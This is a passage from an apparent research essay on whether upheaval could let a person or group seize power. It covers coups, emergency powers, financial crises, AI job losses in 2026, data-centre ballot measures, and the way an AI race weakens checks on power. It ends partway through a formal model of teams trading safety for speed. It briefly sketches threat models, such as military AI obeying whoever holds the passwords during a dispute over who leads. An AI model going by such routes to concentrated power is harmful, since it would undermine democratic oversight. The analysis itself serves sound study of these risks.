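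The same problem affects dictatorships. When the poor threaten a revolution during a slump, the elite can offer them money, but the poor know that the money may stop when the slump ends. Giving them the vote is more convincing because it lets them set taxes in later years too. Acemoglu and Robinson think this is largely why Britain, France, Germany and Sweden became democracies. They also cite Haggard and Kaufman's finding that Argentina, Brazil, the Philippines and several other countries became democratic during severe economic difficulties. Upheaval therefore creates openings for democrats as well as would-be dictators.

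People with a temporary advantage can use it to change the rules. *Institutions as a Fundamental Cause of Long-Run Growth* (Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson, 2005) distinguishes de facto power from de jure power, which political institutions grant by law. In related work, Acemoglu and Robinson argue that groups with de facto power today try to change institutions to gain more legal power in future. A general with troops in the capital may not have them there next year, but a new constitution can reserve seats for his allies for decades. Chile's military government wrote one in 1980, and Chileans rejected proposed replacements in 2022 and 2023. Cunningham and colleagues similarly remark that political elites might use a temporary spike in power from AI to capture institutions.

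Even lasting rules can be overturned, however. Argentina had effective universal male suffrage from 1912, but coups ended democracy in 1930, 1955 and 1976, and it returned in 1946, 1973 and 1983. In the unstable version of Acemoglu and Robinson's model, every crisis gives the group that lost power another chance to take it back.

### Allies with something to lose

Few small groups can take over a state alone, and upheaval can bring them recruits. Hiroi and Omori (2015) found that the risk of a coup rises considerably during major policy changes in societies that have very unequal incomes or that depend on oil, mining or farming. In their account, the losing faction of the elite stages the coup to prevent or limit its losses. Oil wells and farmland are hard to move abroad, so their owners have a strong reason to fight over policy at home.

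Plotters can also reward their allies with what they gain from a coup. Acemoglu and Robinson note that landowners who supported the coups in Venezuela in 1948, Guatemala in 1954 and Chile in 1973 got their land back afterwards. Such rewards help plotters win over supporters, each of whom would rather let others take the risk.

Gassebner and colleagues describe a study by Casper, who found more coups in countries under International Monetary Fund programmes, which usually require spending cuts. He suggests that the economic crisis leads to coups indirectly, because the government has less to hand out to elites and so loses their support.

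A land reform that parliament passes in the normal way can make a government as many enemies as a collapsing currency. If governments respond to AI with large changes in taxation or ownership, the people who lose from those changes might look for allies even while courts and ministries are still working.

### Emergency powers

A leader already in office may be able to exploit a crisis without breaking any law. About 90 percent of the world's constitutions contain rules for states of emergency, according to *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions*. Leaders often stay within those rules. *Unconstitutional States of Emergency* identifies only 115 of the 853 emergency declarations it examines as unlawful.

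In Good Authority's *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency. That can erode democracy* (2019), Anna Lührmann and Bryan Rooney explain why emergencies appeal to leaders. An emergency gives a leader more power and a good argument for having it, since insisting on parliamentary procedure seems unreasonable while the country is under attack. Even would-be dictators now want to look democratic, partly because an open coup could provoke an uprising or foreign intervention.

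Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, declared an emergency after a failed coup in July 2016. By Lührmann and Rooney's count, his government jailed more than 40,000 people accused of plotting, dismissed more than 140,000 from their jobs and shut 1,500 civil groups. In 2017, with the emergency still in force, a referendum approved a change from a parliamentary to a presidential system. The emergency ended in 2018, but the new constitution let Erdoğan keep governing by decree.

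Emergency rules can also outlast a crisis in less dramatic ways. In the United States, Congress needs a joint resolution to end a national emergency, and the president can veto it. An opinion piece in The Fulcrum blames this for declarations that continue for years after the original crisis has passed. An opposition that wins office may also find the new powers useful. Lührmann and Rooney argue that new leaders have less incentive to restore the old rules while they are still trying to establish control.

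Some countries reverse the changes made during an emergency. In the 1970s Indira Gandhi's government in India used a state of emergency to jail opponents and amended the constitution to stop courts from reviewing emergency declarations. Gandhi lost the 1977 election, and India later repealed the amendment.

### What the coup records show

These mechanisms are plausible, but researchers disagree about which causes of coups matter. Gassebner and colleagues reviewed 42 earlier studies and found that their choice of variables varied enormously. A researcher with a favourite theory could probably find a combination that supported it.

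To deal with this, they tested 66 proposed causes on monthly data for 164 countries from 1952 to 2011. The data include 465 coup attempts, about half of them successful. Using a method called extreme bounds analysis, they ran more than three million regressions, each with a different mix of variables. They called a cause robust if at least 90 percent of the distribution of its estimated effects fell on the same side of zero. Most causes failed this test, including army size and governments' precautions against coups.

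Several signs of upheaval passed. The table gives their average estimates, converted into percentage points.

| Difference between countries or years | Change in the monthly chance of a coup attempt |
|---|---|
| Economic growth ten points lower in the previous year | +0.15 |
| One more government crisis in the year | +0.57 |
| One more purge of political opponents | +0.45 |
| One more general strike | +0.14 |

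The average risk of an attempt is about 0.4 percent per country per month, based on 465 attempts in 164 countries over 60 years. The true figure is somewhat higher because many of the countries gained independence after 1952. By this measure, political disorder raises the risk more than a bad economy does. A ten-point collapse in growth raises it by roughly a third, while a government crisis more than doubles it, which adds nearly seven percentage points over a whole year.

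Gassebner and colleagues stress that these are correlations. The figures for crises, purges and strikes are annual, so some of those events may have come after the coup attempt or been part of it. The growth figures come from the year before the attempt, which makes slow growth more convincing as a cause. Slow growth, government crises, purges and civil war also passed a second test, which compared each country with itself over time.

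In *Causes and Triggers of Coups d'état*, Hiroi and Omori (2013) modelled how long each of 152 countries went before its next coup, using data from 1962 to 2007. They found that governments that were neither clearly democratic nor clearly autocratic were the most vulnerable, while very autocratic governments were much less so. Having a mixed government made coups more likely in general and also made triggering events more dangerous.

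Both studies link instability to coups, but they disagree about the economy. Hiroi and Omori found a significant effect of low income but not of slow growth, according to Gassebner and colleagues, who found nearly the opposite. A forecast that AI will cause a recession is therefore weaker evidence of coup risk than a forecast that it will bring down governments or start civil wars.

Hiroi and Omori's result about triggers also means that the same shock can be harmless in one country and dangerous in another, which averages over 150 countries hide. A country whose elections have become unfair and whose courts have lost some independence might enter the AI transition at much greater risk than its calm appearance suggests.

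### Voting after financial crises

Coups are rare in rich countries, so researchers usually study elections there instead. *Going to Extremes* (Funke, Schularick and Trebesch, 2015) uses the results of 827 national elections in 20 advanced economies between 1870 and 2014, and the dates of 103 banking crises. It compares politics before and after each crisis, and then compares recessions that included a banking crisis with those that did not.

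The average vote for far-right parties rose from about 6 percent in the five years before a financial crisis to about 10 percent in the five years after. The estimated average increase, allowing for growth and inflation, was about 30 percent of the earlier vote. Far-left parties did not gain in the same way. Government majorities shrank, particularly after the Second World War, and parliaments became more fragmented. *The political aftermath of financial crises* (2015), a summary of the same research, reports that the number of strikes, riots and anti-government demonstrations more than doubled.

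Ordinary recessions had little or no effect of this kind. Slumps without a banking crisis had much weaker political effects, even when they were just as deep. Funke and colleagues suggest that voters may excuse a slump caused by a war or an oil shock, while a banking crisis looks like the result of greed and bad policy, and bailouts add to the resentment. If they are right, the political effects of an AI investment crash might depend on whether it spread to the banks and on whom the public blamed.

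These results are only indirect evidence about seizures of power. A far-right party with 10 percent of the vote is far from controlling the state, and a fragmented parliament can still pass laws. Most of the effects also disappeared within ten years. The study shows that a financial shock can make a rich democracy harder to govern, which is one part of institutional disorder, but nearly all the democracies in the data since 1945 survived their crises.

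### Emergencies and democratic decline

Lührmann and Rooney estimated that a democracy was 59 percent more likely to decline under a state of emergency, after allowing for factors such as economic development and inequality. They used ratings of political systems from the Varieties of Democracy Institute (V-Dem), which surveys more than 3,000 experts, and found 54 cases between 1974 and 2016 in which a democracy eroded substantially or broke down. Their academic paper, *Autocratization by Decree*, puts the increase in likelihood at 75 percent, using data on sixty democracies.

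The size of this effect depends on the starting risk. If a democracy normally had a 2 percent chance of serious decline in a given year, a 75 percent increase would raise it to 3.5 percent. Most emergencies would still pass without much damage. But 86 percent of democracies that declined significantly during an emergency eventually collapsed.

A correlation of this kind has at least two explanations. An emergency may give a leader powers too tempting to resist, or a leader who already wants to dismantle democracy may declare an emergency partly as a pretext. Turkey seems to fit both. Tortolini (2026), in *State of Emergency and Democratic Backsliding*, concludes that the 2016 emergency accelerated a decline that had begun in 2011.

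*Autocratization and States of Emergency* (Dagan and Benvenisty, 2026) compares South Korea, India, Hungary, Venezuela and Turkey, which all had at least 15 years of continuous democracy before their decline began. In Hungary, Viktor Orbán's government rewrote the emergency rules early on. From 2015 the country went through successive long emergencies over migration, COVID-19 and the war in Ukraine, and the emergency powers often had nothing to do with the crisis. The Israel Democracy Institute's summary describes a clear link between emergencies and faster democratic erosion.

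The five cases can't show how common the process is, because the researchers chose countries where democracy had already declined. The institute acknowledges that many democracies have survived emergencies, and that a regime can change without emergency powers.

Emergency rule is also becoming more common in Latin America, according to an article in Lawfare. In November 2025, for instance, Peru declared a 60-day emergency in several provinces and sent soldiers to help the police fight crime. If a country is already under emergency rule, its leader would need a much smaller shock to justify extending it.

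### How low is the starting risk?

These increases are all relative to a starting risk that is very low in rich, long-established democracies. The political scientist Daniel Treisman pointed out in Good Authority that no democracy had ever failed with income per person above $22,000 or after surviving for 65 years. Chile in 1973 is not an exception to either pattern, because it was much poorer and had been under unbroken elected civilian government only since the end of 1932.

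Treisman estimated how often democracies turn into dictatorships, given their income, growth, political history and neighbours. For the United States, the estimated risk reached almost 1 in 25 a year in the nineteenth century, then fell, with a small rebound during the Great Depression. *How Great is the Current Danger to Democracy?* (Treisman, 2023) calls the probability of a breakdown there "extremely low". According to an earlier abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Is democracy in danger?* (2018), breakdowns tend to happen in poor countries that have little experience of democracy and are in economic crisis.

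Møller et al. (2017) argue that the Great Depression did little to undermine established democracies, even in countries with large totalitarian movements. The upheavals of the 1920s and 1930s destroyed only new and fragile democracies, such as Germany's, which was 14 years old when Hitler became chancellor.

Secure democracies rarely break down, which is the strongest statistical reason to doubt that disorder from AI would lead to a seizure of power in the countries where most advanced AI is being built, China aside. Suppose a secure democracy has a 1 in 10,000 chance of breaking down in a normal year. An upheaval that made a breakdown ten times as likely would raise the chance to only 1 in 1,000. And if Møller and his co-authors are right, the multiplier is probably smaller in such countries. Small yearly risks add up over a long transition, but they start very low.

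Gassebner and colleagues found that neither income nor democracy passed their test, which seems to contradict this. But they counted coup attempts, including failures, while Treisman counted democracies that ended. Gassebner and colleagues cite evidence from Bell that democracy affects whether a coup succeeds more than whether anyone attempts one. They also note that failing such a strict test does not prove a factor irrelevant.

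Treisman's record has limits too. If rich democracies had gone a combined 1,000 years without a breakdown, the true risk could still be as high as 0.3 percent a year, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. Treisman also warns that the pattern could change. Nobody knows exactly why wealth protects democracy. If part of the protection comes from rulers' need for a large, educated workforce, AI might remove it while income per person kept rising. This is speculative, but it is a reason not to assume that democracies with incomes above $22,000 per person will always be safe.

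### Backsliding without a crisis

Coups and sudden breakdowns are only part of the danger. Huq and Ginsburg (2018) found that the risk of a rapid collapse into authoritarian rule had declined over the previous 25 years, while the risk of gradual erosion had risen sharply. They thought that the United States faced a real danger of erosion and that its constitution offered weak protection. Elected leaders who try to overstep their limits usually succeed. *Power Acquisition and Leadership Survival* counts 106 attempted executive coups between 1945 and 2020, of which 86 (81 percent) succeeded, compared with about half of ordinary coups. However, the count may omit leaders who tested the limits and quietly backed off.

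Recent data show that wealth protects democracies less against erosion than against collapse. Re: Russia reports that 44 countries were becoming more autocratic in 2025 and 18 more democratic. It describes an unprecedented decline in democracy in the United States as the most consequential development of the year. It also reports somewhat fewer episodes of decline than in 2015–2020, so the worldwide trend may have passed its peak.

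This answers the objection about rich countries but complicates the argument from disorder, because many of these declines began without an acute crisis. Turkey's started five years before the attempted coup, and India's began after an ordinary election in 2014. Hungary fits the argument better, since Orbán won in 2010 after a financial crisis had forced the country to borrow from the International Monetary Fund. But his government made sweeping changes to the constitution in its first year, well before the long series of emergencies. If elected leaders can weaken a democracy in calm conditions, preventing disorder would leave much of the danger in place.

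President Yoon Suk Yeol did not need disorder to declare martial law in South Korea on 3 December 2024, but he might have needed it to succeed. The country was well above Treisman's income threshold, and there was no war, uprising or economic collapse, only a bitter dispute between Yoon and a parliament that the opposition controlled. Yoon banned political activity and sent soldiers to the National Assembly. But crowds gathered outside, parliamentary staff held the soldiers up, and some of the security forces hesitated. Within about three hours, 190 members had reached the chamber and voted unanimously to end martial law. Because parliament could still meet, hesitating officers had a clear answer about whom to obey.

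## Could job losses from AI cause that kind of upheaval?

Forethought lists job losses first among the ways AI may disrupt society. Job losses would create an opening for a seizure of power only if AI destroyed many jobs quickly and the losses then brought down governments or set institutions against each other. A bad economy alone is probably not enough. In Gassebner and colleagues' records, a government crisis raised the risk of a coup attempt far more than a slump did.

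### The American job market in late 2026

US unemployment was 4.0 percent in November 2026, down from 4.5 percent a year earlier, according to the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026). Among people with a bachelor's degree, who do much of the office work that AI can help with, it fell from 2.9 to 2.4 percent.

These figures look better than they are. Rainey (2026) points out in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* that the unemployment rate fell in November because people left the labour force, which shrank by a million over the year. Employers also cut 6,000 more jobs than they added, when analysts had expected a gain of about 90,000. If the share of adults in the labour force had stayed at 62.5 percent, its level a year earlier, and all the extra people were looking for work without finding any, unemployment would be about 5.1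 percent. This is an upper limit, because many people leave the labour force to retire or study. But the share has barely changed since January, and the number of people outside the labour force who want a job fell by 547,000 in November. If AI were driving more and more people to give up looking, the share should be falling and the number who want a job should be rising.

Few people are losing their jobs. In October the layoff rate was 1 percent, close to a record low, and there were more vacancies than unemployed people. Irwin (2026), in *White-collar opportunities drive job openings*, reports that vacancies rose by 162,000 in finance and insurance and by 108,000 in professional and business services, two of the fields that seem most exposed to AI. One month's rise proves little, but a wave of automation would have made vacancies in these fields fall.

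Companies' own announcements give more reason for concern. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counts the job cuts that US employers announce and the reasons they give. Companies blamed AI for 28 percent of November's cuts, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026). That is about 21,000 jobs, up from 1,265 in October. Cameron's *AI Layoff Fears Linger Despite Data Center Revolt* (2026) gives a total of 121,401 for the first ten months of the year. Adding November brings the total to about 142,000, or 13,000 a month. Newsroom America's *US Job Openings Hold Steady at 7.5 Million in September* (2026) puts all layoffs and discharges that month at 1.6 million. AI therefore accounts for less than 1 percent of normal layoffs, if the reasons companies give are true.

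Job cuts blamed on AI may not be caused by it. Kate Fortmueller, who studies labour in the film industry, told Newsweek that AI often seems to be a "convenient boogey-man" for cuts that executives wanted to make anyway. But the count of announced cuts also misses jobs that are lost when companies stop replacing people who leave. Consumer goods makers and insurers, as well as technology companies, now attribute cuts to AI, and some of their plans run for years. Procter & Gamble, for example, intends to cut its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30 percent by 2030 (Blumenfeld, 2026, *Challenger Report*).

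According to the same report, employers announced 41 percent fewer job cuts in the first eleven months of 2026 than in the same period of 2025. But more than half of the drop came from government, which had made exceptionally large cuts the year before, and technology companies announced 16 percent more cuts than in 2025.

### Forecasts that disagree less than they seem to

In May 2025 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, warned that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10 to 20 percent within one to five years. With today's labour force, 17 to 34 million people would be unemployed, up from 6.9 million. In July 2026 Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, wrote that he saw no significant effect of AI on the US labour market. *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong* (Lichtenberg,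 2026) compares the two views.

McCrory found that unemployment had not risen faster among workers whose jobs contain many tasks that people use Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to automate than among workers whose jobs contain few. He thinks this is because AI's abilities are very uneven. Claude handles some tasks in many occupations but not every task in any of them, so people still have to direct the work and catch mistakes. He did not expect AI to raise unemployment noticeably over the following year.

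His forecast runs to the middle of 2027, while Amodei's runs to May 2030, so both could be right. Goldman Sachs's economists fall between them. In November they said that an AI layoff wave had yet to materialise, and they expected a weak but stable job market through 2027 and larger displacement after that. More than 200 economists and AI researchers signed a statement titled *We Must Act Now* in July 2026. The signatures show that concern extends well beyond the people who sell AI, though they are not evidence of how many jobs will be lost.

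The data are therefore good evidence that AI has not yet caused mass unemployment, but much weaker evidence about unemployment in 2029. McCrory's argument depends on AI remaining unable to do whole jobs. If AI becomes able to do them, employment in the affected occupations could fall quickly after years of little change.

### Young workers

The clearest sign of damage before 2026 was among people at the start of their careers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen tracked monthly employment using records from ADP, the largest US payroll company. From late 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 13 percent relative to less exposed work. Older workers in the same occupations saw no similar decline. This may be because AI can replace textbook knowledge more easily than experience.

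Sharply rising interest rates and the end of a hiring spree at technology companies in 2022 could also explain the pattern. The three economists allowed for shocks that hit whole firms and found the same pattern outside the technology sector, which makes this explanation less likely but does not rule it out. In another 2025 study, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard matched surveys of Danish workers to official records of their pay and hours and found that AI chatbots had made almost no difference to either.

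Both the American payroll study and McCrory's analysis could be correct. Official statistics usually assign unemployed people to the occupation they last worked in. A graduate who has never had a job has no such occupation, so a comparison between occupations is likely to miss the people AI hurts most. Some of them will also have gone back to university or taken work in a shop, so they don't count as unemployed.

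If AI mainly closes off entry-level jobs, the political effects could be slow to appear. Young people who cannot start a career have plenty of reason to be angry, but the harm builds up one graduating class at a time, with no single event, such as a factory closure, to prompt protests.

### The same losses at two speeds

How quickly AI eliminates jobs may matter more than how many it eventually eliminates. Suppose it eliminates 12 million American jobs, about 7 percent of the total, and the economy creates 67,000 new jobs a month that the displaced workers can take. US jobs grew by that much a month on average over the year to October 2026, so the figure is a rough guide to what a sluggish economy can absorb.

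| | Over 3 years | Over 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs lost per month | 333,000 | 50,000 |
| Increase over 1.6 million normal monthly layoffs | 21% | 3% |
| Displaced workers still without work at the end | 9.6 million | None |
| Unemployment rate at the end, if nothing else changes | Nearly 10% | 4% |

US employers hired 5.4 million people in October, and 5.2 million left or lost their jobs, according to Newsroom America's *US Job Openings Hold Steady at 7.7 Million in October* (2026). Most of those hires filled jobs that somebody else had just left, so displaced workers depend on the much smaller number of additional jobs. That number matters more to them than normal turnover, which makes even the faster losses look small. The number of people without work grows by about 266,000 every month in the fast version and doesn't grow in the slow version.

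Retirement makes the difference larger. If a working life lasts 40 years, about 4 million Americans retire each year. Employers could shed 12 million jobs over 20 years without firing anyone, by not replacing one retiree in seven. To shed them in three years through retirement alone, they would have to replace almost no retirees. The slower loss would still hurt young people if no new kinds of work appeared, because they would otherwise have filled those jobs.

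Unemployment insurance, which pays people part of their former wage while they look for work, would also be under much less strain in the slow version. Most US states pay it for up to 26 weeks. In late 2025, just under two million people were receiving it. If every displaced worker claimed for six months, the fast version would add about two million claimants, roughly doubling the programme, while the slow version would add 300,000. By the end of the third year in the fast version, more than seven million people would have used up their benefits and still be out of work.

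The offices that process unemployment claims could probably manage. The fast version adds about 77,000 claims a week, and these offices received more than six million in a single week in the spring of 2020, though many people waited a long time for their money. The 26-week limit on benefits is a bigger problem. Congress can extend it, and after the 2008 financial crisis some people could claim for up to 99 weeks. Displaced workers' income in the third year would therefore depend on a vote in Congress, which might itself be badly divided.

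All this assumes that new work keeps appearing. In June 2026 Amodei suggested that significant, lasting job loss might be intrinsic to AI. If AI also takes the new jobs, spreading the losses over 20 years would only delay the same result.

Even if automation is gradual, job losses can come in bursts. Goldman's economists warn that the full effect of AI might not show until a recession. In earlier recessions, employment in routine occupations fell sharply and did not recover. Nir Jaimovich and Henry Siu's *Job Polarization and Jobless Recoveries* (2020) found that nearly all the loss of routine jobs in the United States since the mid-1980s took place around recessions. Companies seem to put off painful reorganisations until a slump forces them to act. Twenty years of automation might therefore concentrate job losses in three or four bad years, each of which would look more like a rapid transition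 than a gradual one.

### What machines and imports have done to politics

Farm labourers in southern England used to spend much of the winter threshing, which meant beating grain from its stalks by hand. By 1830 machines were taking over this work. That year labourers began smashing the machines, burning hayricks and demanding better pay. The unrest, known as the Swing riots, included nearly 3,000 incidents.

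Bruno Caprettini and Hans-Joachim Voth, in *Rage against the Machines* (2020), used old newspaper advertisements to work out where farmers had threshing machines, and found that parishes with machines were roughly twice as likely to have riots. This might only mean that farmers bought machines where labour relations were already bad, so they used soil type as a check. The machines were most useful for wheat, which grows well in heavy soil, so heavy soil gave farmers a reason to buy one without itself giving anyone a reason to riot. Parishes that had more machines because of their soil also had more riots. The effect was weaker where labourers could find other work nearby and stronger where enclosure had taken away the common land they relied on.

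This is the best evidence that labour-saving technology can cause widespread violence. But the British state never came close to losing control. The authorities hanged 19 people and shipped about 500 to Australia. The prime minister, the Duke of Wellington, lost a vote in Parliament during the riots and handed power to the opposition in the normal way. Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck (2015) found that constituencies close to the riots elected more supporters of parliamentary reform in 1831. The following year Parliament gave more people the vote. As in Acemoglu and Robinson's model of democratisation, the threat of revolt led the elite to share power.

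In modern democracies, researchers have mostly found effects on voting. Massimo Anelli, Italo Colantone and Piero Stanig (2021) studied 13 western European countries between 1999 and 2015. Because someone who loses a factory job to a robot may be working in a warehouse by the time of the survey, they estimated which job each person would probably have held before the robots came, based on characteristics such as age and education. They combined this with how easily machines could do that job and how fast the country was installing robots. People more exposed to automation were more likely to support the radical right, even after allowing for their views on immigration and cultural change.

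Carl Benedikt Frey, Thor Berger and Chinchih Chen examined in *Political Machinery* (2018) whether the increased use of robots had changed the outcome of the 2016 US presidential election. Support for Donald Trump was higher in areas that had become more exposed to robots. By their estimate, Hillary Clinton would have won Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, and therefore the election, if exposure had not increased in the years just before the vote. But Trump won each of those states by less than one percentage point, so even a small effect could have changed the result. The study is better evidence that robots had some effect than that they had a large one.

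*Importing Political Polarization?* (2020), by David Autor, David Dorn, Gordon Hanson and Kaveh Majlesi, is a similar study of Chinese imports, based on US elections from 2000 to 2016. Areas that faced more competition from China became more likely to elect Republicans to Congress, and Fox News gained viewers there. Moderate Democrats lost ground to conservative Republicans in mostly white counties and to liberal Democrats in counties where most people belonged to minorities. Campaign donations also became more polarised. The four economists call their evidence strong but not definitive.

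Caprettini and Voth counted riots, and the other studies measured votes, donations, television audiences and political views. None measured a seizure of power. They show that losing work to machines or imports can make people angrier and politics more divided, but that is much less severe than the disorder in a country whose generals disagree about who is president.

The modern shocks were also small compared with the AI forecasts. Chinese imports are commonly estimated to have eliminated up to 2.4 million US jobs between 1999 and 2011, or about 17,000 a month. Even the slow version of the AI forecast in the table is three times as fast. The imports had large political effects because the losses were concentrated in certain towns, especially those that depended on furniture or textiles. A national average can therefore hide a lot of local damage. AI might spread its losses more evenly, because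 nearly every city has accountants and call centres, but nobody has yet seen enough AI job losses to know.

### Who benefits when people lose their jobs

People who lose their jobs do not necessarily support whoever seizes power. Gary King, Ori Rosen, Martin Tanner and Alexander Wagner (2008) found that when a slump left six million Germans out of work, the unemployed turned mainly to the Communists. The Nazis did particularly well among voters who were poor but had work, such as small shopkeepers and farmers, whom unemployment benefits did not protect. Job losses probably helped Hitler partly by frightening people who still had something to lose.

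Many unemployed people withdraw from politics. In the early 1930s Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel studied Marienthal, an Austrian village whose textile factory had closed. They had thought unemployment might make people more radical, but they found resignation. Villagers borrowed about half as many books from the library as before, though they had far more free time, and many cancelled their political newspapers.

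Public resignation can help someone take power. In March 1933, with about a quarter of Austria's workers unemployed, Chancellor Engelbert Dollfuss used a procedural dispute in parliament as an excuse to govern without it. When Social Democrats took up arms the following February, a call for a general strike largely failed, which historians attribute partly to workers' fear of losing their jobs. But in Germany in 1920, a general strike helped defeat a military coup within days. If AI could keep offices and power stations running without their staff, a strike would be a weaker defence, whether or not there was rioting. This route from job losses to a seizure of power gets less attention than mass anger and would not show up in studies of voting.

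Ozturk (2026), in *Governing AI's Creative Destruction*, makes the more common argument that lost jobs and economic insecurity may help authoritarian populists win support. The commentary has no new data, but the voting studies make the argument plausible. The argument also fits the record of democratic backsliding better than that of coups, since backsliding begins with an elected leader.

### Countries that survived mass unemployment

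In 2013 unemployment was about 26 percent in Spain and above 27 percent in Greece, both higher than the top of Amodei's range. More than half of young Greeks who wanted work had none. The Greek economy had shrunk by about a quarter since 2008. Greece also had a history of military rule, after a group of colonels seized power in 1967.

Greek politics did become chaotic. The country held four national elections between 2012 and 2015, and its old centre-left party collapsed. Golden Dawn, a neo-Nazi party, won about 7 percent of the vote. In the summer of 2015 the banks closed for three weeks. But the army stayed out of politics, governments changed through elections, and the courts kept working. In 2020 a court found that Golden Dawn's leaders had been running a criminal organisation.

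These two cases are strong evidence against the idea that unemployment on the scale Amodei describes would be enough to create an opening in a rich democracy. They aren't decisive, because both countries belonged to the European Union, and Greece received enormous loans from its partners. A country like the United States could not count on a rescue of that size. Greeks and Spaniards could also hope that jobs would come back when the economy recovered, as many eventually did, while people who lose their jobs to AI might have no such hope.

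The United States went through a much faster shock in 2020. Unemployment rose from 3.5 percent in February to 14.8 percent in April as COVID-19 closed businesses. Within weeks, Congress added $600 a week to unemployment benefits, which gave many people more than they had earned at work. The state kept functioning. The attack on the Capitol in January 2021 came out of a dispute over an election result, and by then unemployment had fallen by more than half. Governments can evidently prevent much of the harm from very sudden job losses if they are willing to spend heavily. But in 2020 the cause was obvious, few people blamed the unemployed, and most expected to go back to work. It might be harder to agree on generous payments for people who lost their jobs to AI while their former employers made record profits.

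### The votes on data centres

The US midterm elections of 3 November 2026 gave some evidence of how people express their anger at AI. Much of that anger was about data centres, the large buildings of computers that train and run AI models. Bonatesta (2026), in *Voters favored limiting data center development*, reports that voters sided against data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. They approved 27 measures that restricted or opposed data centres, including five complete bans, and rejected 13 that would have favoured them. The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a requirement for extra review of industrial projects. Lundry (2026), in *Data Center Doldrums*, counts 47 measures, 46 of which went against data centres.

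Most of the results weren't close. In Wilmington, Ohio, about 80 percent of voters chose to overturn the city council's rezoning of farmland for data centres, even though the developer's deal had reportedly already collapsed. In Piqua, Ohio, where Meta plans a $1 billion data centre, residents voted to remove the mayor and two city commissioners who had supported it, according to *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (Stanciuc, 2026). *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (PBS News, 2026) notes that Democrats who took a hard line on data centres also won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia from Republicans.

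Politicians had begun to respond before anyone voted. In September the Republican governor of Texas, Greg Abbott, told the state's environmental regulator to halt permits for data centres. He still lost to Gina Hinojosa, who had promised a moratorium. This is how a working democracy should handle public anger. Opponents collected signatures, won votes and removed officials, and the losers will leave office.

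The elections are much weaker evidence of what would happen after mass job losses. Voters cast about 260,000 votes on the measures in total, many of them in places where opponents had already organised. People also weren't voting mainly about jobs. Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, lists their worries as water, electricity, land, noise and pressure on local utilities. Lundry thinks the election was about the cost of living, and that data centres were the part of that problem voters could see. An NBC exit poll that Stanciuc cites suggests otherwise, since 56 percent of voters said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily when they chose a candidate for Congress. The question did not separate AI from data centres, so the poll doesn't show how many people were thinking of AI itself.

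Half the respondents in a Reuters/Ipsos poll worried that someone in their household could lose a job to AI, though more, 77 percent, worried about electricity bills, according to Traders Union's *U.S. voters show resistance to AI data center expansion, Reuters/Ipsos poll finds*. But these were fears about future job losses, and unemployment was only about 4 percent when people voted.

A data centre is also unusually easy to block, because a town can refuse to rezone the land. The town can't stop a bank in another state from replacing its call centre with software. If people repeatedly vote against job losses and the losses continue, they may lose faith in voting, and we can't tell from November's results what they would do then.

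But opposition could slow AI down. Stanciuc reports a Goldman Sachs estimate that states likely to restrict data centres hold about 45 percent of planned US capacity. Era Dabla-Norris and Anton Korinek, in an analysis that Cameron describes, contrast a future of runaway job displacement with one in which regulation and public scepticism limit the use of AI and keep the effects on workers manageable. In the second future, anger at AI would help spread the job losses over more years. However, Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* warns that a slowdown in construction could badly affect technology companies' business models. If the companies' lenders also got into trouble, the result might be a banking crisis, and in Funke and colleagues' data banking crises did more political damage than ordinary recessions.

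## Does the race to build AI weaken the checks on power?

A town can refuse to rezone land for a data centre, but it can't make a rival company or a foreign government build more slowly. Fear of falling behind is one reason companies and states keep building despite public opposition. Job losses would put pressure on institutions through angry or frightened voters. A race could also weaken institutions from within, because governments in a hurry may change how they work.

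### From a race to an opening

Testing takes time, so a company that fears losing its lead may do less of it. Missed faults are more dangerous in military systems than in shopping apps, where they lead to refunds. For example, a system that carries orders from an army's headquarters to its units could fail when those orders matter most.

Armies may also start using AI before anyone has settled whose commands it should follow. In Singh's account of coups, most officers wait to see who is winning, and a government can sometimes use that delay to recover. Software that directs drones may act without that delay. If two people claim to be president, it will follow whoever holds the right passwords, whether or not that person is the lawful president, unless it has a built-in rule for such disputes. This is true even if nobody designed it to be loyal to one leader.

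Governments that fear spies tell fewer people what they are doing. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed more than 100,000 people, and Congress paid for it while only a few members knew its purpose. In 1943 the secretary of war asked Senator Harry Truman, whose committee was investigating military spending, not to investigate it. Truman got his first full briefing on 25 April 1945, thirteen days after he became president. Nobody used this secrecy to seize power, and in 1946 Congress voted to put atomic energy under a civilian commission. But for several years most members of Congress could not have objected to a misuse of the project, because they did not know it existed.

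Rivalry also gives a government a reason to combine its companies' best researchers and chips in a single programme. Whoever ran that programme would have enormous access to these resources, in calm years as well as in a crisis. A race can therefore make a seizure of power easier even if it never causes disorder.

### A mathematical model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of the idea that competition erodes safety. Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works rather than causing a disaster.

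Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. If e is 0, a team does not care who wins, and if e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, and both know that the leader's capability is ahead by a gap of Δ. The leader chooses safety level s. The follower can overtake only by choosing a safety level below s − Δ, so it compares two options:

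- If it overtakes by the smallest possible margin, its AI works with a probability of almost s − Δ, so overtaking is worth about s − Δ.
- If it lets the leader win, it gets 1 − e when the leader's AI works and nothing when it doesn't, so this is worth s(1 − e).

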